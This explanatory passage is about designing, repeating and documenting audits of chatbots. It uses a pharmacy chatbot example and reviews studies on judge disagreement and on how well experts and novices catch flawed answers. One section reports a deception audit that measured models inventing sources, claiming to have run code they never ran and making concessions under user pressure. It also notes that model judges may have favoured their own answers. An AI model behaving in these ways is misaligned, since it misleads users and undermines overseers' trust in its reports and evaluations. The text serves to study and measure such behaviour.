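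## Repeating an audit and documenting it

Suppose the pharmacists report that 15% of the chatbot's answers are flawed, and the chatbot's supplier repeats the audit and gets 8%. The supplier may have improved the chatbot, used more lenient scorers or drawn easier questions. Nobody can tell which without knowing how the two audits differed.

### Three kinds of repetition

The easiest way to repeat an audit is to rescore the answers already on file. The pharmacists score the same 200 answers again a few weeks later, or run a model judge over them a second time. The answers haven't changed, so any change in the flaw rate comes from the scoring. Rescoring can expose a vague rubric or an inconsistent scorer, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot would give the same answers tomorrow.

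To test that, the pharmacists put the same 200 questions to the same version of the chatbot again and score the new answers with the same rubric. The rate can now change because the answers vary or because the scoring does, so they need the rescoring results to separate the two. They could also draw 200 different questions from the logs, which would add the sampling variation that a confidence interval describes.

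In the most demanding kind of repeat, a new team redoes the whole audit using only the written record. The new team trains its own scorers, collects its own answers and makes its own decisions wherever the record has a gap. This tests whether the first result depended on habits the first team never wrote down. A different result is hard to interpret because so much has changed at once, but the teams can narrow the cause by scoring each other's saved answers. If they still get different rates from the same answers, at least part of the difference comes from the scoring.

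### One deception audit, many results

Fogliato and colleagues at Microsoft, whose deception audit had 24 cells of five cases each, measured how much the result of such an audit changes when auditors repeat it or change one of their methods. Their software, ASSERT, runs an audit from a specification file that states the behaviour under audit, the context in which people use the chatbot, and the model and settings for each stage. Each stage saves its output, so auditors can replace the judge, for example, without collecting new conversations.

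The team audited GPT-5.5. They counted a conversation as deceptive, regardless of intent, if the model misrepresented something in a way that could change what the user understood or decided. Misrepresentation was judged against the facts and documents supplied with the scenario. The judge applied ten criteria. Six described deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a source or claiming to have run code it never ran. Four described honest behaviour that a situation might call for, such as admitting uncertainty. A conversation complied only if it passed every criterion that applied.

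The 120 scenarios combined the six deceptive behaviours with four kinds of pressure. The user could rely on the answer for a decision, assert something false, challenge a contradiction, or ask for something official, such as an explanation suitable for an audit. Another model, Grok-4.3, wrote the scenarios and played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.5 judged the results. Under this baseline specification, 82% of the conversations were compliant.

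| Change from the baseline | Conversations | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 82% |
| Same judge scores again, five times | Original | 81–83% |
| New conversations from the same scenarios, three times | New | 82–87% |
| GPT-5.5 plays the user | New | Above 90% |
| Looser evidence rule | Original | About 80% |
| Stricter evidence rule | Original | Above 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 judges | Original | 80% |
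| Grok-4.3 judges | Original | 95% |

Rescoring barely changed the rate, but new conversations changed it by up to five points. Fogliato and colleagues treat smaller changes as run-to-run noise. Three sets of new conversations are few for measuring noise, so the true range is probably a little wider.

Changing the methods had larger effects. When GPT-5.5 replaced Grok-4.3 as the simulated user, compliance rose above 90%. The audited model may have behaved better with that user, or the user may have given it fewer chances to deceive, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The evidence rule mattered about as much. The looser version let the judge flag a criterion on any plausible evidence, while the stricter one required direct and unambiguous evidence.

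Compliance also varied with the kind of pressure, from 77% when the user asserted something false to 87% when the user wanted something official. Each kind had only 30 conversations, so the difference is about three conversations and could easily be chance.

Replacing the judge moved the rate from 80% to 95% on identical transcripts. Even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, whose overall rates differed by only two points, disagreed about whether 26 of the 120 transcripts were deceptive. Between them they flagged 36 transcripts and agreed on only ten of those. Their kappa across all 120 was about 0.30. Opus more often objected to mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often objected to literal factual errors.

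The ten-part rubric doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. When the judges made one overall decision about each transcript, GPT-5.5 and Opus both reported 84% compliance but still disagreed on 20 transcripts. Fogliato and colleagues compared the judges only with one another, so their results don't show which judge is most accurate.

They also ran smaller versions of the exercise on other topics. In an audit of how a model responds to people in crisis, the choice of scenarios moved the rate by more than 30 points. In an audit of whether a model infers sensitive facts about users, none of the changes moved the rate by more than about six points. The pharmacists therefore can't apply the margin from the deception audit to advice about medicines, and have to vary their own methods to see how much the results change.

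### When a difference between models counts

Fogliato and colleagues then audited three models with the same scenarios and had each model judge every conversation. The percentages are the shares that complied.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 audited | Opus 4.7 audited | Grok-4.3 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus each ranked themselves first as judges. They differed most on Opus's 120 conversations, of which GPT-5.5 flagged 43 and Opus flagged four. They may have favoured their own answers, though Grok-4.3 didn't rank itself first. An auditor who used only one judge would have found a clear winner and had no sign that another judge would have picked a different one.

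Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between models as decisive if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable changes of method produce. This is a good default, but it can be too strict, because a judge that is ten points harsher on every model changes their rates without changing the gaps between them. It is better to recalculate the gap under each method. The gap counts if it is too large for sampling error and run-to-run noise to explain, and if it keeps the same direction and a meaningful size under every reasonable alternative.

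By that rule, the audit can't rank GPT-5.5 against Opus. GPT-5.5 leads by 18 points with one judge and trails by 17 and 4 with the other two. Opus beats Grok-4.3 with all three judges, by 14, 30 and 2 points, but the 2-point gap is well within the noise. The evidence favours Opus over Grok-4.3 but isn't conclusive.

The rule depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Grok-4.3 flagged only 11 of the 360 conversations, and a judge that passes nearly everything will find little difference between any two models. If auditors drop such a judge after seeing its results, they can choose their conclusion. They should list the alternatives beforehand and exclude a judge only if it fails a requirement they set in advance, such as catching a minimum share of planted errors.

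The same reasoning applies when the pharmacists compare two versions of their chatbot. Suppose one scorer finds a flaw rate of 16% for the old version and 8% for the new one, while another finds 13% and 12%. Both scorers found an improvement, but the pharmacists shouldn't announce that the update halved the flaw rate.

### When new people do the scoring

Human scorers can be as hard to replace as model judges. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat published experiments in which people rated computer-written text. Usually two laboratories repeat each experiment separately. The original researchers supplied detailed information, and the laboratories followed a common procedure. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) combines three years of results.

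Their main measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, values from about 10 to about 30 medium, and higher values poor. Of the 26 sets of ratings they list, 8 count as good, 13 as medium and 5 as poor.

Experiments with more raters tended to repeat better, as did those in which raters compared texts instead of scoring each one alone. The two worst results came from tasks in which people counted redundancies or facts that contradicted the source. The measure may exaggerate the problem in these tasks, because dividing by a small average count makes even a small change look large. These patterns are only hints, since 26 experiments are few and differ in many ways at once, but an audit in which two people count flaws shares several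 features with the experiments that repeated poorly.

One of the poor results came from a task much like the pharmacists' audit. In 2022, August and colleagues had two raters check 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues gave the same definitions to two doctoral students in psychology in *ReproHum #0033-05* (2025). In the original study, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from the three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system with the lowest error rate in the original study now had the highest by a small margin.

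The new raters could search the internet and were instructed to do so when they weren't sure. They reported spending about three hours on the task, or roughly 36 seconds per definition, although Florescu and colleagues had allowed six hours. Server logs showed that one of them went back through the definitions to adjust earlier answers. The original raters included study authors. Any of these differences might have affected the results, and two raters per group are too few to separate their effects.

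Belz and colleagues then had two language models rate the definitions, and the models' ratings put the three systems in the same order as in the original study. This slightly supports the original result, but models often share mistakes. Belz and colleagues stress that a human team that disagrees with the models hasn't necessarily done poor work.

Repeating an audit sometimes produces different scores but the same ranking. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues had people rate the fluency of the same definitions used in the original study. The scores were lower, but the three systems compared with one another much as before. In another repeat, raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories. All three sets of text scored more than half a point lower on a five-point scale but stayed in the same order. An audit that compares two chatbots may therefore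 be more reproducible than one that reports a single flaw rate, although the factual-error ratings are a reason not to rely on this.

Sometimes the original experiment is at fault. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, reports flaws in every experiment they selected for repetition. These included loading the wrong system's outputs, excluding participants or responses without setting a rule beforehand, and reporting incorrect numbers. The wrong outputs would be very hard to spot without the original files.

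### What the record must hold

The record of an audit should cover each of these influences on the rate. The rate changed when a different simulated user produced the conversations, so the record needs the full text of every prompt, including any standing instructions to the chatbot, and the model's exact version and settings. The rate also changed by ten points or more between the looser and stricter evidence rules, so the record needs the exact rubric the scorers used, not a summary. Different judges and different people gave different rates, so the record must identify any model judge by version and state each person's qualifications, training, time and tools.

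Two judges can report nearly the same rate while flagging mostly different conversations, so the record includes each scorer's raw labels from before any discussion, followed by the adjudicator's decisions. It also lists every excluded case with the reason, and every departure from the plan. If the pharmacists discard ten confusing answers, a new team must be able to put them back and recalculate the rate.

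A short record for the medicines chatbot might look like this. The details are invented.

| Entry | What the pharmacists write |
|---|---|
| Aim | Estimate the share of first answers to medicines questions that contain a false statement, omit a necessary warning or cite an invented source |
| Model and settings | Live customer chatbot, version 4.1; supplier's default temperature, value not disclosed; web search off; answers collected on 16 April 2026 |
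| Prompts | Customers' wording with personal details removed; the chain's standing instructions to the chatbot saved in full |
| Case selection | Random 200 of the medicines questions logged from January to March; sampling code and random seed saved |
| Collection | New conversation for each question; each asked once, and 50 asked twice more to check stability |
| Rubric | Version 1.2, frozen on 10 April after a pilot on 30 other answers |
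| Scorers | Two community pharmacists with 6 and 11 years' experience; both practised on 20 answers; neither helped build the chatbot |
| Time and tools | About four minutes per answer; official leaflets, a library database and publishers' websites; no AI assistance |
| Raw labels | Both scorers flagged 20 answers, one scorer flagged 15, and both passed 161 |
| Adjudication | A third pharmacist upheld 9 of the 15 disputed flags |
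| Exclusions | Four refusals, reported separately |
| Deviations | The supplier updated the chatbot on 15 April, after 120 answers; the pharmacists kept those answers and collected all 200 again |
| Scorer check | Over this audit and two earlier ones, the same process caught 30 of 40 planted errors and wrongly flagged 1 of 50 sound answers |
| Result | 29 of 196 answers flagged, or 15% (95% interval 10% to 20%); about 18% after correction for scorers' errors |

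The files behind the table matter more than the table because another team could use the saved answers and raw labels to rescore everything or apply a different rule for disputed flags. If the pharmacists had counted every answer that either scorer flagged, the rate would have been 18% before any correction, and if they had required both flags, it would have been 10%.

Researchers often leave out many of the details needed to repeat an evaluation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer computer-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 such details and counted any mention, even if it was vague. Not every detail applies to every study, but they expected most papers to report 15 or 16, and the median paper reported seven.

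Most papers gave the number of texts (85%) and the number of scorers (77%). Only about half included the scorers' instructions, about 30% explained how disagreements were resolved, and 6% described filtering out bad data. The papers came from conferences on language technology, so reporting in other fields may be better or worse.

Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph, based on their own study, to show that good reporting can be brief. But the paragraph gives the readers' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, while their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Auditors can avoid such mismatches by having software fill in the reported figures from the saved labels.

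### Who the auditors are and what they can see

Even a complete technical record may not mention that the developer paid the auditors or gave them two days. Staufer and colleagues designed audit cards to record this context. An audit card covers six subjects: the auditors, what they evaluated, how they did it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the report and can respond to it. Throughout the card, auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can publish the card separately or include its contents in an existing report.

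The entry on access records whether auditors could only send questions and read answers or could also inspect the model's internals, and whether they tested the model with its safeguards on. The entry also covers time, money, computing power and anything the developer put off limits. A report of "no serious problems found" means less if the auditors had only a weekend to work and had no access to the version customers use.

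The entry on integrity covers who chose the auditors, who paid them, what other ties they have to the developer, and what their contracts forbid them to publish. It also covers opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor likely to give a favourable verdict. The pharmacists would have to disclose that they work for the chain whose chatbot they are auditing. Their employment doesn't invalidate their findings, but a reader would want to know whether their managers could change or suppress the report.

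These were the weakest parts of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues reviewed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the auditors evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Only seven reports gave any information about access or resources. Three covered auditor selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for the people hired to provide human comparison scores. None stated what would make its findings obsolete. The pharmacists could add that their result becomes obsolete when the supplier changes the model or the chain changes its standing instructions.

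The review measured how much the reports disclosed, not how well the work was done. It covered documents from 2023 to early 2025, and practice may have changed since. An audit card can also contain false information, such as a ticked box for "no conflicts of interest", though a specific false statement is easier to challenge than silence. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra paperwork could burden small teams, which is a fair worry if it takes time away from checking answers.

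### Reporting standards

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is the closest fit for the pharmacists. It is a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. The CHART Collaborative developed its 12 items through a systematic review, a survey of 531 people from several countries, and meetings of a 48-member expert panel (*Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, 2025). A companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), explains the items and their 39 parts. The last item covers conflicts of interest, funding, ethical approval, protection of patients' information, a study protocol, and where to find the data, code and model settings.

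A completed checklist can still leave questions open. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* gives page numbers for funding and data access but has "N/A" beside the request for a study protocol. A reader can't tell whether the researchers had no protocol or had one and didn't share it. Without the protocol, nobody outside the team can check whether the study deviated from it.

General standards for language models are less settled. When NIST invited comments on its draft benchmark guidance until 31 March 2026, it said consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft guidance is voluntary. Because it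 deals with automated tests, it would help the pharmacists more with documenting their prompts and settings than with documenting their human scorers.

The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) published in July doesn't cover how to build one's own evaluation or how to interpret the results, and the pharmacists need both. They would do best to use CHART as the main checklist, add the audit-card questions about access and independence, and keep the raw files needed to rescore the answers.

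### What to publish and what to hold back

The fullest record is the most useful to another team, but publishing all of it can spoil the test. Once the 200 questions are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages in bulk. The chatbot could then do well on those questions without improving on anything else. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

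Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair, whether the reference answers are right, or whether the auditors dropped inconvenient questions without saying so. A sensible compromise is to publish the rubric, the sampling method and a random portion of the questions with their answers and labels, and to show the rest to an outside reviewer who agrees not to share them. The pharmacists can also publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. If they release the questions after a year, readers can use the code to confirm that these are the ones they used. Either way, they should draw new questions for the next audit.

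Customers' privacy is a different problem because it still needs protecting after a year. Removing names may not be enough, since a question that mentions a rare disease, a child's age and a small town could identify a family. The pharmacists can publish reworded questions, but they should say that they reworded them and keep the originals under restricted access, because a tidier question may get a better answer. If a reworded question would still identify someone, they should leave it out of the public file and count it among the questions withheld.

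The auditors deserve some privacy too. Staufer and colleagues suggest reporting their backgrounds in anonymous or combined form. "Two community pharmacists with 6 and 11 years' experience" gives readers most of what they need without names. With only two scorers, though, colleagues at the same chain could probably guess who they are, so the scorers should agree before anyone releases labels that show how many planted errors each of them missed.

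## How many flaws novices and experts detect

An audit record states the scorers' experience because readers expect a pharmacist to catch more flaws in medicines advice than a shop assistant would. To measure the difference between experts and novices, researchers have to give both groups the same answers and compare their verdicts with reference labels that neither group supplied. Few studies do this. More often, researchers use the experts' verdicts as the reference labels, which shows how often novices disagree with experts but not how often the experts are wrong.

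### Lay people and medical graduates on the same answers

*MEDHALU*, a 2026 conference paper by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, comes close to a fair comparison of novices and experts. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, they hired 30 experts with at least a first degree in health or medicine and 30 novices with no such background. All were native English speakers in the UK. The paper doesn't report how many of the experts had ever treated patients. Both groups judged the same 500 answers to health questions, split into ten batches of 50. Three people from each group judged each batch and had two hours to finish it, or a little over two minutes per answer.

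The team took questions with trustworthy answers from three existing collections and instructed GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write plausible wrong answers. Some contradict medical fact, such as the claim that pneumonia is mainly caused by cold weather. Others contradict themselves, such as one that lists fresh fruit as a cause of allergies and then recommends a diet of fresh fruit. The rest, slightly more than a third of the flawed answers, don't properly answer the question. For example, the response to a question about what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum was only that the customer should be careful because the chemical can cause damage. About 74% of the answers in the full collection have one of these three types of flaw.

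The paper reports its results mainly as macro-F1, which takes some explaining. For flawed answers, precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of flawed answers that get a flag, which is the same as the detection rate. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for flawed answers and the F1 for sound ones. The first auditor in the pharmacy example, who caught 24 of 40 flawed answers and wrongly flagged 8 of 160 sound ones, has an F1 of 0.67 for flawed answers and 0.93 for sound ones. The resulting macro-F1 of 0.80 seems respectable even though the auditor missed 40% of the flaws.

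On HealthQA, a set of short questions based on articles from a health website, the experts had a macro-F1 of 0.79 and the lay people 0.65. On MedicationQA, which consists of consumers' questions about medicines, the scores were 0.71 and 0.57. On LiveQA, a set of longer questions from the public to the US National Library of Medicine, they were 0.57 and 0.47. Tossing a coin would score about 0.48 on LiveQA if the sample had the same mix of flawed and sound answers as the full collection.

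Plain accuracy would be misleading here because so many answers are flawed. The experts judged 73% of the MedicationQA answers correctly, but someone who flagged every answer without reading it would have been right about 74% of the time.

#### Misses and false alarms

Macro-F1 hides the two rates an auditor needs most, but anyone can estimate them from the paper's other figures. If *A* is accuracy, *R* is recall averaged over flawed and sound answers, and *b* is the share of answers that are flawed, then the detection rate is

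*D* = [*A* − 2(1 − *b*)*R*] / (2*b* − 1),

and the false-alarm rate is

*F* = 1 + *D* − 2*R*.

For the experts on HealthQA, *A* is 0.81, *R* is 0.84 and *b* is about 0.75, so they caught about 78% of flawed answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of sound ones. The lay people caught about 59% and wrongly flagged about 9%. These estimates again assume that the sample had the same mix as the full collection. They match the experts' published precision only loosely, so they could be fairly inaccurate.

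On all three sets, the experts caught more flaws than the lay people, by 13 to 19 percentage points. They were no better overall at avoiding false alarms, with a rate slightly higher than the lay people's on two sets and slightly lower on the third. On HealthQA, where the true flaw rate was about 75%, an audit by these lay people would have estimated it at about 46%, and one by the experts at about 61%.

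#### The experts' poor result on LiveQA

Agarwal and colleagues call LiveQA challenging but don't test why the experts did so badly on it. One possible reason is that its questions are longer, averaging 42 words compared with seven or eight in the other two sets, and often include personal circumstances. For example, an airport worker who meets hundreds of people a day asks when it is safe to go back to work without exposing them to shingles. A reader has to work out what that person needs to know before deciding whether an answer misses the point, and two doctors could reasonably disagree.

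Chance may have contributed too. If the team sampled the three collections in proportion to their size, the experts saw about 59 LiveQA answers, and their estimated false-alarm rate of 44% on that set is based on only the 17 or so that were sound.

#### What the labels record

The reference labels apparently record what GPT-3.5 was told to write, and models don't always follow instructions. If GPT-3.5 was told to write a wrong answer but wrote an acceptable one, an expert who passed it would be marked as having missed a flaw. Random labeling errors like this would lower both groups' scores and shrink the gap between them.

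Agarwal and colleagues defend the labels by reporting that the experts agreed with them with an average kappa of 0.83. That is hard to reconcile with the experts' accuracy of 59% to 81%. Even on HealthQA, where the experts were most accurate, the estimated error rates imply a kappa of only about 0.57. The 0.83 figure may have been calculated from each trio's majority verdict, but the researchers don't say so. They also give the number of medical experts as 30 in one place and six in another.

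The paper also doesn't explain how the team obtained the sound answers. If they came from the original collections and GPT-3.5 wrote only the flawed ones, a difference in style could have helped both groups tell them apart. The size of the gap between novices and experts is therefore uncertain, though its direction was the same on all three sets.

#### How the experts checked

The experts said they reached their verdicts by combining what they already knew with searches of trusted references. These included UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice, which are written for clinicians, and WebMD and the NHS website, which are for the public. The paper doesn't report whether the lay people looked anything up, so some of the experts' advantage may come from checking more or from knowing where to check. A lay person who had opened the NHS page on pneumonia would have had a good chance of catching the error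 in the answer about cold weather.

The team also gave GPT-4 the experts' explanations and had it judge the answers again. Its macro-F1 on HealthQA rose from 0.57 to 0.64, still well below the experts' 0.79. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models might make better use of the explanations.

### A behaviour that trained raters find hard too

Auditors can look up the cause of pneumonia in a medical textbook, but they have no such reference for judging whether a chatbot has been too quick to take someone's side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They distinguish three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the person, offer another way of seeing the situation (reframing), or endorse the person's own view of what happened and who is to blame. One of their examples of endorsement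 is "They clearly don't respect you", which presents a guess about someone's motives as a fact.

Two trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies, and 94 American adults without that training rated the same replies and 30 others. Each reply received about three lay ratings. Chi and colleagues counted a behaviour as present only if both trained raters had marked it. The lay majority detected 18 of 30 such instances of endorsement (60%, interval 42% to 75%). When both trained raters judged endorsement absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

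Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot, but their results for the other behaviours complicate this.

| Behaviour | Lay majority detected it when present | Lay majority reported it when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

The last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a rough measure of how well people can tell whether a behaviour is present. It is almost the same for all three behaviours, so the lay raters may have recognised endorsement as well as they recognised comfort but been more reluctant to report it. If so, clearer instructions could raise their detection rate, though false alarms would probably rise too.

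The trained raters also had trouble with endorsement. The kappa between them was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. These kappas measure agreement on severity scores, so they can't be converted into a detection rate, but they suggest that a third trained rater would also have missed some of the 30 confirmed instances. Nobody measured how many, so the lay majority's 60% should be compared with an unknown expert rate, not with 100%. Chi and colleagues kept only the instances on which both trained raters agreed, which probably excluded the hardest ones, where lay people might have done worse.

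The average lay score agreed with the average trained score at 0.41, about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, however, so this comparison makes lay raters look more reliable than they are individually. Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another on endorsement (0.08 on a similar measure), so an auditor would learn very little from one lay person's rating on this criterion.

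Part of the disagreement may concern values. Many people would expect a friend to say "you were right to be angry", even though this endorses a judgment. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, so the lay raters overlooked a behaviour that an audit would still have to define as a flaw. Asking them whether a reply was helpful wouldn't have revealed the endorsement either. Replies written in the role of a friend contained more endorsement than those written in the role of a therapist, but lay people rated them almost equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

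### When the experts are the standard

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied trust in bad medical advice in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, published in *NEJM AI* and first released as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). A language model answered 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four practising physicians rated whether each answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The team classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. It ran three experiments, each with about 100 online participants, drawing on 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers written by doctors.

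The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the advice. They may have noticed some difference in accuracy, since they rated the high-accuracy answers above the doctors'. The study doesn't give a detection rate, because these ratings don't show whether participants judged an answer to be flawed. The low-accuracy class also covers a wide range, since four votes of "maybe" were enough to put an answer in it even if no physician had rejected it.

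Lay readers are also generous to replies that people write. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, judge empathy in conversations. In one set of conversations, the crowd workers saw strong signs that the responder understood the other person's experience in 50% of cases, while the experts saw them in 20%. In another set, at least one crowd worker gave credit for validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations where the experts found the reply dismissive. Several crowd workers judged each reply and only one had to be generous, so the 48% probably overstates how lenient a typical worker was.

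For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the best-known warning about crowd workers, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark individual errors in the output of leading machine translation systems from a 2020 competition. The translators clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and they ranked the systems very differently from the crowd workers who had scored them for the competition. Some automatic measures matched the translators' judgments better than the crowd workers' scores did. The crowd workers had given overall scores instead of marking errors, so part of the difference may come from the method. Translation systems have also improved greatly since then.

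### Law, programming and science

Most of the evidence from law comes from mistakes that reached a judge. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that courts have sanctioned both lawyers and people representing themselves for citing authorities that don't exist or don't support the argument. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with citations that a model had invented or misdescribed. Legal training doesn't guarantee that someone will look up a case. But these filings can't show whether lawyers catch more false citations than other people do, because nobody knows how many each group removed before filing. The software in *Who Checks the Citations?* also found errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were available, so chatbots aren't the only cause of bad citations.

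In programming, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested whether business users could judge a model's data analysis from a plain-language explanation of its code. The researchers warned participants to distrust the model and paid them for doing so, to separate their ability to find errors from their willingness to look. The study had no expert group for comparison, but the paper cites earlier work in which both novices and experts had difficulty finding errors in generated code.

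The closest comparison in science is by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, who had a model developer and two NASA scientists label errors in the same answers. The developer and the scientists used almost the same number of labels but shared only some of them, so subject knowledge changed which kinds of error people described much more than how many kinds. But a label could apply to one answer or to many, so similar numbers of labels don't mean that they found similar numbers of flawed answers. The developer was a novice in aircraft noise but, unlike a typical lay reader, knew how language models fail.

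### The results side by side

The rates for Agarwal and colleagues are the estimates worked out above.

| Study and material | Experts | Novices' result | Experts' result | Source of reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, short health questions | Graduates in health or medicine | Caught 59%, false alarms 9% | Caught 78%, false alarms 10% | Apparently GPT-3.5's instructions |
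| The same study, medication questions | The same | Caught 55%, false alarms 33% | Caught 73%, false alarms 27% | The same |
| The same study, long consumer questions | The same | Caught 47%, false alarms 39% | Caught 60%, false alarms 44% | The same |
| Chi and colleagues, endorsement | Two raters from a counselling programme | Majority caught 60%, false alarms 14% | Not measured | The two experts |
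| Shekar and colleagues, medical advice | Four practising physicians | Rated low-accuracy answers about level with doctors' | Not measured | The four experts |
| Freitag and colleagues, translations | Professional translators | Ranked the systems very differently | Not measured | The translators |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues, answers about papers | Two scientists | Developer used 34 of 49 error labels | Used 35 of 49 | None |

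Only the first three rows give both kinds of error for both groups, and all three come from one study. They support the common belief that experts catch more flaws, but they are weak evidence for predicting how many more a pharmacist would catch in the medicines audit.

### Why the gap varies

Some flaws are easier to detect than others. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged medical advice from a chatbot in a series of scenarios. They rejected one piece of inaccurate advice, about chest pain, 41.7% of the time, and another 76.5% of the time. This 35-point difference within one group is larger than any gap between the groups in Agarwal and colleagues' study. False alarms also varied. About 3% of participants rejected an accurate answer on chest pain, and about 30% rejected one about a child with a high fever. A researcher could therefore find a large gap between novices and experts,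 or almost none, depending on the scenarios chosen.

The gap between novices and experts should be widest when readers need knowledge of the subject to detect a flaw. For example, a reader has to know or look up that methotrexate tablets are usually taken once a week, whereas anyone who reads carefully can see a self-contradiction. Agarwal and colleagues didn't break down people's results by type of flaw, but the GPT models detected self-contradictions more easily than false medical facts. The gap may be small for invented references because neither group may think to check them, as most of the NASA scientists didn't on their first reading.

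#### Who counts as an expert

A loose definition of "expert" can hide the gap between novices and experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several in various sentences. Crowd workers who said they were experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%, although English wasn't their first language. The researchers suspect that many crowd workers hadn't understood "expertise in English language" to mean linguistics.

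Counting students as experts can also make experts look weaker than they are. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on AI advice about skin conditions, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from the lead author's department, a wrong diagnosis with a fluent explanation lowered the lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students who did the physicians' task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. The participants were making diagnoses with help from an AI system, not auditing its answers, so the figures don't belong in the table above. But the students' results are a reason to be careful with studies that count anyone with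 medical training as an expert. Agarwal and colleagues' group of graduates could have included people with years of practice and people with none.

#### What they can look up

Access to sources should narrow the gap between novices and experts for some flaws but not others. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, but deciding whether it supports the argument requires reading and understanding the judgment. Similarly, the best version of the software in *Who Checks the Citations?* reliably detected cases that didn't exist or had the wrong name, but struggled with misquotations, wrong page references and misrepresented content.

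If the pharmacists gave shop assistants the official leaflets, the assistants would probably catch many wrong doses. They might still miss a necessary warning because they didn't realise that the customer's "blood thinner" was warfarin, or didn't know which leaflet to open. A study that allows searching measures people's research skills as well as what they remember, so it is closer to an audit than one that bans searching, provided that both groups get the same sources and time.

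### Answering well and catching a wrong answer

An exam might not help the pharmacists pick good scorers, since GPT-4's good exam score didn't guarantee that it could detect flaws well. Shekar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 beat the pass mark on practice papers for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. Yet in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 detected flawed health answers about as well as lay people did, with macro-F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.57. Newer models may do better at both tasks, and people may differ from models.

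An exam question directs a pharmacist's attention to a specific fact, such as how often patients with arthritis take methotrexate. Most pharmacists would say once a week. In an audit, "once a day" might appear in the fourth sentence of a clear and otherwise correct answer about side effects, and the pharmacist has to think to question it. Omissions are harder still to detect, because the auditor has to think of the missing warning without any cue from the text.

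Long answers also create more opportunities for false alarms. An auditor who correctly judges 98% of true statements will wrongly flag about 18% of answers made up of ten true statements, if the mistakes are independent.

People can sometimes catch a flaw in an answer they couldn't have written. A shop assistant who knows nothing about allergies can notice that an answer lists fresh fruit as both a cause of the problem and a recommended food, or find that a cited article doesn't exist. The pharmacists would therefore learn more about prospective scorers, with or without a pharmacy degree, by asking them to find planted errors than by giving them an exam.

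## What novices and experts look at, and how sure they are

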